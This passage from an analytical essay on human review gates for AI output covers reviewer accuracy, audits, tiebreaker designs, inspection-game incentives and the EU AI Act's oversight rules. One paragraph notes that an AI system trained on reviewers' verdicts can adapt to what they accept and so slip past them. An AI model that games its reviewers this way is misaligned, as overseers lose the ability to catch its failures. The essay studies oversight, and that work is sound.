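The tool's design seems to matter. In the safety experiments, people who saw an AI's candidate answers corrected fewer of its errors. Similarly, when Jain and colleagues showed raters the AI's reasoning and verdict on the 280 difficult sentences, this helped where the AI was right and did harm where it was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71% to 79% where the AI was right and did no detectable harm where it was wrong. If a rater's disagreement counts as rejecting the AI's verdict, d′ rises from about 0.9 to 1.2.

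After the same pool of raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. An organisation that adopts an aid for new reviewers should test it again once they have experience.

The record of an AI's work often already contains evidence of its mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to examine 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Software that shows reviewers these contradictions could help more than another summary of the output.

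Checking one suspected error is also easier than judging a whole piece of work. In a system built by Nie and colleagues, an AI model first searched a solution for possible errors, and a second step then checked whether each was real and serious enough to make the solution invalid. The system rejected a solution only if the second step confirmed such an error. On research-level problems, the area under the ROC curve was 0.68 (d′ of about 0.7) when the model judged whole solutions and 0.90 (d′ of about 1.8) when it judged specific errors.

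Splitting the job raised the catch rate on the Putnam solutions from 38% to 70%, with the same 5% limit on false rejections. Training the second step raised it to 90%. The researchers deliberately used fairly weak AI reviewers. The method might also suit a weak human reviewer well, with software listing two or three claims to check against the guidance, but these studies didn't test that.

### Practice items and specific faults

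If the problem is a badly placed threshold for rejection, reviewers need to find out when they have rejected good work. An organisation can add outputs of known quality to the review queue without identifying them, then tell reviewers the right answers afterwards. These outputs have to include good answers that look odd, and false rejections have to count as errors, as in the test that Peh and colleagues designed.

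The mix of seeded items matters too, since seeding mostly faulty answers would teach reviewers to reject more. But if only 5% of seeded items are faulty, the organisation needs hundreds of them to estimate the catch rate. It can instead seed a higher share of faulty items and weight the scores to compensate. If half of the seeded items are faulty, the real failure rate p is 5% and L = 10C, a reviewer who earns one point for each failure caught should lose (1 − p)C / (pL) = 1.9 points for each good item rejected. The threshold that earns the most points on seeded items is then also the best one for real work. Reviewers still need to know that failures are much rarer in real work than among seeded items.

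Alternatively, reviewers can rate how suspicious each answer looks, and the organisation can decide which ratings count as rejections. Nie and colleagues set a cut-off for their AI system using 100 solutions known to be valid. To be 90% confident of rejecting no more than 5% of valid solutions, they chose a cut-off that at most one of the 100 exceeded. On new problems, the system rejected 2 of 50 valid solutions and 45 of 58 invalid ones. When the same model voted on whole solutions, no cut-off met the requirement, so it had to accept every solution.

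Organisations can also require a reviewer to name the fault before rejecting an answer. If the volunteer can point to something specific in 80% of the failures but only 40% of the good answers they would otherwise have rejected, H falls to 55%, F falls to 12%, and the break-even rate drops from 4.3% to 2.2%. The numbers are invented, but the emissions experiment supports the general idea, since people who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong. A volunteer who misremembers the savings limit will still confidently name a fault that doesn't exist, but a colleague can then look up the limit in a minute.

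Reviewers should also say why a fault matters. Nie and colleagues ran their system on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in all of them, and experts confirmed the mistakes. In every case, the main conclusions still held after correction. A rule that rejected any paper containing an error would have rejected all 11.

### Rejections that lead to a second look

In mammography, a reader's suspicion leads to more tests, and a weak reviewer's rejection can likewise be a request for someone else to check. Suppose an expert with d′ = 3 and a neutral threshold is available, but an hour of the expert's time is worth five times as much as an hour of the volunteer's. Take one volunteer review to use time worth 0.1C and one expert review 0.5C. At a 5% failure rate, the net values per thousand outputs are:

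| Arrangement | Failures stopped (of 50) | Good outputs lost (of 950) | Value of time used | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer can reject | 35 | 293 | 100C | −47C |
| Expert reviews everything | 47 | 63 | 500C | −97C |
| Volunteer flags, expert decides | 32 | 20 | 264C | +39C |

The volunteer isn't good enough to make the final decision, and the expert's time is too valuable to spend on every answer. Using both is worthwhile because the volunteer's flags raise the failure rate among the answers the expert reads from 5% to about 11%. The calculation assumes that the expert judges independently, but an expert who sees "rejected" at the top of the page may look for reasons to agree.

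If no expert is available, a flag could instead trigger a simple check, such as looking up a disputed figure or asking the client one more question. If an answer is easy to correct later, the organisation can release it at once and check it afterwards. Clients then don't wait for good answers, but some will briefly have wrong ones, so releasing first is unsuitable where a failure does immediate or permanent harm.

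### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

The researchers compared this with giving people the AI's advice, using ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether an offender would be arrested again. Independent judgement with a tiebreaker was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled difference of 4.45 points. The researchers recombined judgements that people had already made and did not test teams working in this way.

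The improvement came from cases where the AI was right. Accuracy in those cases was about 10 points higher with an independent tiebreaker than with advice. People who disagreed with correct advice changed their minds only 34% of the time, while the tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy was about 12 points lower with the tiebreaker, which rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. People who disagreed with bad advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Accuracy was still higher overall with the tiebreaker because the AI was right in 77% of cases. Giving people advice could be the better choice if the AI's mistakes do much more harm than its correct answers do good.

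For a yes-or-no decision, this arrangement is the same as requiring two rejections, because the AI's answer changes only if both people disagree with it. If errors are independent and wrongly rejecting an answer is as bad as wrongly accepting one, two people who are each right 69% of the time improve on the AI only if it is wrong more than about 17% of the time. One such person improves on it only if it is wrong more than 31% of the time. To improve on an AI that is right 95% of the time, each of the two people would have to be right more than 81% of the time. Berger and colleagues compared their arrangement mainly with giving people AI advice. Where people with advice did worse than the AI alone, the tiebreaker narrowed the gap.

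The tiebreaker needs to be good at the task. In the datasets that allowed this comparison, people in the least accurate third did 17 points better than with AI advice when the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third. They did about a point worse than with AI advice when the tiebreaker was as weak as they were. The arrangement also did worse than advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people were right only 51% of the time. An organisation with one experienced adviser and several volunteers should therefore save the adviser for disagreements, which occurred in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

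Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's work suits decisions with a few possible answers. A volunteer could first decide whether a client's savings affect a payment, but writing a full page of advice first would defeat the purpose of having the AI.

### Measuring a gate

To choose among these arrangements, an organisation needs to know p, H and F. It can estimate all three by keeping rejected outputs on file and having a competent person audit separate random samples of accepted and rejected outputs, without knowing which are which.

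Suppose the volunteer's team reviews 5,000 answers, accepts 3,361 and rejects 1,639. An auditor reads 200 from each group and finds 5 failures among the accepted answers and 21 among the rejected ones.

- Missed failures are 5/200 of 3,361, or about 84.
- Caught failures are 21/200 of 1,639, or about 172.
- The failure rate, p, is (84 + 172) / 5,000, or 5.1%.
- The catch rate, H, is 172 / 256, or 67%.
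- The false rejection rate, F, is (1,639 − 172) / (5,000 − 256), or 31%.

The estimate of F is accurate to within about two percentage points, but H could be anywhere from about 47% to 86% because its estimate rests on only five missed failures. The auditor would need to read about 900 accepted answers to estimate the share that are failures to within one percentage point. Estimating H by adding seeded failures takes less work, though they may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

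An organisation that only wants to know whether the gate is worthwhile can start with the sample of rejected answers. The auditor found that 10.5% of these rejections were right, slightly more than the one in eleven (9.1%) needed to break even if review is free. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 16%, so the gate could be doing either good or harm. Finding out which would take more audits than there are rejected answers, and would hardly be worthwhile, since a gate this close to breaking even gains or loses little. If the AI's failure rate had been 1%, about 4 of the 200 sampled rejections would have been right. The interval would then run from about 0.5% to 5%, and the organisation could be confident that the gate was doing harm.

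If reviewers see only flagged outputs, the auditor needs a third sample from the unflagged ones, because confident errors go unnoticed there. The auditors also need enough time. When Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases that the Los Angeles court had approved, at least three trained law students checked each case, spending about 14 minutes per check. The majority verdict counted. They found that the court should have refused 4% of the judgments outright and awarded less money in 10%. Because the court had approved every case in the sample, the audit could reveal its missed failures but not its false rejections.

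## Severe failures, accountability and AI that responds to review

An audit of a few hundred outputs can measure a failure rate of 4%, but it will almost certainly miss a disaster that happens once in 20,000 outputs. Such disasters are the best reason to keep a weak reviewer. Suppose an AI agent can pay invoices, delete records and file legal documents, and a person must approve each action. Nearly all the actions are fine, but a few would do irreversible harm. Even a small chance of stopping one of those harmful actions might justify many false rejections.

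### Rare disasters

Suppose that stopping a disaster is worth as much as 10,000 good outputs (L = 10,000C). For a reviewer with d′ = 1 and a neutral threshold, and with free review, the break-even base rate is

p* = 0.31C / (0.69 × 10,000C + 0.31C) ≈ 0.0045%

This reviewer is worth having if more than about one output in 22,000 would be a disaster. A ratio of 10,000 is plausible for irreversible actions, because a false rejection often causes only a delay. If the reviewer wrongly blocks an invoice today, it can go out tomorrow, but a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

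But severity can also justify not using the AI for the task at all. With the same L, rejecting every output is better than relying on this reviewer if more than about one output in 4,500 would be a disaster. The gate is the best choice only between these two rates, which differ by a factor of five, and few estimates of rare disasters are that precise. The table shows how a tenfold error changes the net value per 1,000 outputs.

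| Disaster rate | L | Weak reviewer's gate | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000C | +383C | about 0 |
| 0.001% | 10,000C | −239C | −900C |
| 0.01% | 1,000C | −239C | −900C |
| 0.1% | 10,000C | +6,606C | +9,001C |

If the true value of either p or L is a tenth of the estimate in the first row, the gate does harm. If either is ten times the estimate, the organisation would do better not to use the AI for this work.

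Both numbers are hard to estimate. An organisation that has used an AI 10,000 times without a disaster can only be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.03%. Within that range, the best policy could be no gate, a gate or a ban. L is often a guess about something that has never happened, and two sensible people can differ by a factor of ten.

The catch rate is also uncertain, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. At the break-even rate, someone who reads 50 outputs a day would see a disaster about once every two years. If each review takes time worth 0.1C, the break-even rate for the neutral reviewer is about 0.006%. If the same reviewer drifts into approving nearly everything (c = +2), they catch only 7% of disasters and the break-even rate rises to about 0.016%.

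### Disasters that the reviewer can't recognise

These figures assume that the reviewer can recognise a disaster as well as any other failure, but d′ may be close to zero for the worst failures. A wrong clause in a legal filing can look just like a right one. In the EduPanel experiment, the mistake about DNA looked fine to all twelve teachers.

At d′ = 0, H equals F wherever the reviewer sets the threshold. Before counting review time, the gate's net value per output is then

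pFL − (1 − p)FC = F[pL − (1 − p)C]

The part in square brackets is the average gain from rejecting an output picked at random. If it is negative, the gate loses value, and the reviewer does least harm by rejecting nothing. If it is positive, the gate gains value, but rejecting the same share of outputs at random would gain as much, and rejecting all of them would gain more. A reviewer with d′ = 0 is therefore never the best option, however severe the disaster. For example, with L = 10,000C and one disaster in 5,000 outputs, rejecting 31% at random gains about 309C per thousand outputs, while rejecting everything gains about 1,000C.

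The argument from severity therefore depends on whether weak reviewers can recognize the disasters. Some are easy to recognize, as when a volunteer who knows nothing about databases sees that an instruction to delete every client's record needs a second look. The online raters in the experiments by Shi and colleagues did much better with unsafe robot plans than with most other tasks. Weak reviewers are probably more useful for judging an action with obvious consequences than for judging the reasoning behind it.

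An organisation can take advantage of this by requiring approval only for a short list of irreversible actions. Disasters then make up a larger share of what reviewers see, as they do when reviewers check only doubtful outputs. Backups, spending limits and cancellation periods also help, because they reduce the harm from disasters that no reviewer would recognise.

### When the failure rate depends on the gate

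The break-even calculations treat the failure rate as fixed, but the people who build or operate an AI may take more care, or less, because someone will review its output. Economists study this with the inspection game, in which one side decides whether to take care and the other decides whether to check.

Suppose a contractor supplies AI-written answers to an advice charity. Careful preparation takes the contractor effort worth e, and each rejection loses the contractor m. To keep the game simple, careful work is always good and careless work always fails. If the charity reviews a share x of the answers, carelessness raises the chance of a rejection by x(H − F). The contractor therefore takes care only if

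x(H − F)m > e

The contractor has no reason to take care if the charity never reviews, and the charity has no reason to review if the contractor always takes care. In equilibrium, the contractor is careless some of the time and the charity reviews some of the time, each just often enough that the other can't gain by changing. The charity is indifferent between reviewing and not reviewing when the share of careless work equals the break-even base rate, p*, where reviews gain as much as they lose.

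If the volunteer is the reviewer, L = 10C and each review takes time worth 0.1C, then 5.7% of the work is careless. If a rejection loses the contractor five times as much as the effort of taking care is worth, the charity reviews about 52% of the answers. The gate seems to be worth nothing when its value is measured at that 5.7% rate, but all of the work would be careless if the charity abolished it. A calculation that treats p as fixed can therefore undervalue a gate that deters carelessness.

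The charity can do better by committing in advance to review slightly more than 52% of the answers, whatever it finds. The contractor then always takes care, so every rejection is false. The reviews lose about 213C per thousand answers, but they are still worth doing because the contractor would become careless again without them.

A weak reviewer deters less because deterrence depends on H − F, the same quantity that determines whether an AI can learn from a reviewer's verdicts. If H equals F, careful work is as likely to be rejected as careless work, so the contractor gains nothing by taking care. The incentive is also much weaker when care only makes failures less common. If care lowers the failure rate from 5% to 1%, the chance that the volunteer rejects the work falls by only 1.5 percentage points. For care to be worthwhile, the contractor's loss from a rejection must then be more than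 65 times the effort of taking care, even if the volunteer reviews everything. With a perfect reviewer, the loss must be more than 25 times that effort.

A gate can also make people less careful. Developers may test an AI less thoroughly, or release it earlier, because they expect a reviewer to catch its mistakes. Suppose the failure rate is 1% without a gate and 3% with one. The volunteer misses 31% of failures, so about nine failures per thousand outputs still get through, compared with ten without the gate. In the same thousand outputs, the volunteer also rejects about 299 good ones. If the failure rate rose more than 3.2-fold, more failures would get through with the gate than without it.

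The system may also adapt to what reviewers accept, which lowers H. This can happen when it is trained on their verdicts, as in the experiments on human approval, or when staff keep whichever instructions to the AI get the most approvals. The organisation therefore needs some evidence from outside the review, such as what later happened to clients, and should keep it out of the AI's training.

### Purposes other than catching errors

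*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), an American law review article, distinguishes correcting errors from several other roles people may have in an automated system. For example, a person may keep the service going when the system breaks down, give reasons for its decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, take responsibility, or slow things down. The net value formula leaves out most of these roles. A gate that lowers net value could still be worth keeping for one of them, but only if the reviewer actually performs that role.

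When an AI does harm, people want to know who is responsible. A reviewer's signature identifies someone, but holding that person responsible is fair only if they could have prevented the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one standard that requires the system's behaviour to be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A volunteer who can block an answer but can't tell whether it is right meets only the second of those conditions. The manager who chose the AI, assigned the reviewers and could shut down both the AI and the review is usually a better person to hold responsible.

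Someone who loses a benefit or is refused a loan should be able to have a person hear their challenge to the decision. A reviewer who approves the output before the decision is issued has usually not heard their side. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, in some circumstances, to demand human intervention in a decision based solely on automated processing and to contest it.

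A nominal reviewer might weaken this right. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humanwashing* that some GDPR protections no longer apply once a person has even a small part in the decision. They compare vague claims about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green their products are. European case law limits the danger. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about credit scores, that a decision can count as automated if the score was decisive, even when a person had the formal power to decide otherwise.

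When the volunteer rejects a good answer, the client will probably never learn that it existed, so they can't contest the rejection. A fair procedure would let people challenge the reviewer's decisions as well as the AI's.

People may accept an AI's decisions more readily if they know that a person approves each one. If that person can't tell good decisions from bad, the public's trust is misplaced, and a scandal could destroy it. Some people may still prefer to be judged by a person, even if a machine would be more accurate. That preference is reasonable, but it supports having a person make the decision rather than having a weak reviewer approve the machine's.

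Reviewers can report repeated errors as well as block outputs, but some faults can't be seen in any single case. Gaube and colleagues illustrate this with software that assesses job applicants' video interviews. In their example, one set of overseers checks individual applicants for problems such as poor sound or an accent that the software transcribes badly, while another watches for shifts in the ratings of whole groups of applicants. Even a skilled reviewer who sees one interview at a time can't detect a bias of a few percentage points.

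### Ben Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and found two main flaws. People are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. A government agency can buy a bad system, point to the official who has the last word, and leave that official to take the blame. In terms of the inspection game, a reviewer who can't stop failures may still make the agency and its supplier less careful.

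Green proposes moving the main safeguard from individual overseers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. A gate staffed by weak reviewers could pass this test only if the agency had measured how often they catch failures and how often they reject good work.

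Policy has continued in the direction Green criticised. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the default safeguard in American plans for AI in government, including the White House's policy framework and new state laws. Green has also observed that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

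One reply is that people can oversee algorithms well under the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges, as Green's argument would suggest, the irony that organisations often adopt AI to improve on human judgement and then ask people to supervise it. But it finds the evidence on oversight mixed and tries to identify what makes oversight effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists the 2024 paper's four conditions. Overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The volunteer has the first and often lacks the second. The reply is convincing for capable reviewers, such as the child-abuse hotline workers who recognised wrong scores, but gives little support to gates with weak reviewers.

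Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. Laux proposes designing oversight as democracies design public offices, on the assumption that the people who hold them will sometimes fail, with measures such as limited terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. *Humans in the Loop* calls on policymakers to regulate the person and machine as one system instead of carelessly adding a person to the machine. Both proposals are compatible with Green's, since they also move much of the responsibility from the reviewer to the institution.

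A more practical objection is that an agency might drop its reviewers and never build the institutions that should replace them. Where that is likely, a reviewer who can report problems may be better than none. But this only weakly supports giving the reviewer a veto.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 is less demanding than many summaries suggest, because it contains no general requirement for a person to approve every output. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use or follow it in a particular case, and stop the system.

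The exception is remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Letting either of two reviewers block an output increases false rejections, as it did with the volunteers. The rule can still be sensible here, because acting on a false match may mean accusing an innocent person.

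Article 14 requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an AI's output, but it contains nothing about relying on it too little or about the false rejections that can result. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions. They warn that providers may respond by designing systems that encourage people to overrule correct outputs, for instance by displaying doubts about the result. The organisation using the system and the people whose cases it decides would each bear some of the loss from these mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards under the Act should draw on research into all the relevant biases.

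They also recognise a possible defence of the one-sided wording, which is that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate some human error to keep power over decisions with people. That choice is coherent, but it doesn't require weak reviewers. Article 26 obliges organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An organisation that assigns review to people who can't judge the output may therefore be failing to comply with the Act.

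None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

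### Vetoes, samples, appeals and audits

Few of the purposes behind human oversight require a person to approve every output.

| Purpose | Approval of every output? | Other ways to achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing irreversible harm | Only for the irreversible actions | Backups, limits and delays |
| Decisions that the law reserves for a person | Yes, by someone competent | None |
| Someone answerable | No | A named manager who can change or stop the system |
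| A right to contest | No | A prompt appeal to a competent person |
| Public legitimacy | Usually not | Public approval beforehand and published audits |
| Information about faults | No | Random samples, complaints and monitoring of groups |
| Deterring carelessness | No | Random reviews at a rate announced in advance |

Two executives at Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker and consultancy, make a similar distinction in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They think a chatbot that approves reimbursements may need a person to review its decisions, while one that helps customers find a form needs only periodic oversight. Their test is whether the decision has serious consequences. The organisation should also ask whether the available reviewer can judge the decision.

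Oversight can also be limited to a system's overall results. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, gives the example of an AI that decides on pay rises. The overseers would make sure that the results stayed within a set level of parity, without examining individual decisions.

Sampling lets an organisation use better reviewers. In the inspection game, an expert with d′ = 3 who checks 44% of outputs deters carelessness as much as the volunteer who checks all of them. If the expert only grades outputs and doesn't block them, the outputs can go out without delay, and a mistaken grade doesn't deprive anyone of a good answer. But failures in the sample then reach people before anyone notices them.

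Appeals have a different weakness, since people use them only when they suspect a mistake. Someone whose claim fails will often ask why, but a client who hears that she isn't entitled to a payment may believe it. The organisation has to look for wrong answers of that kind itself.
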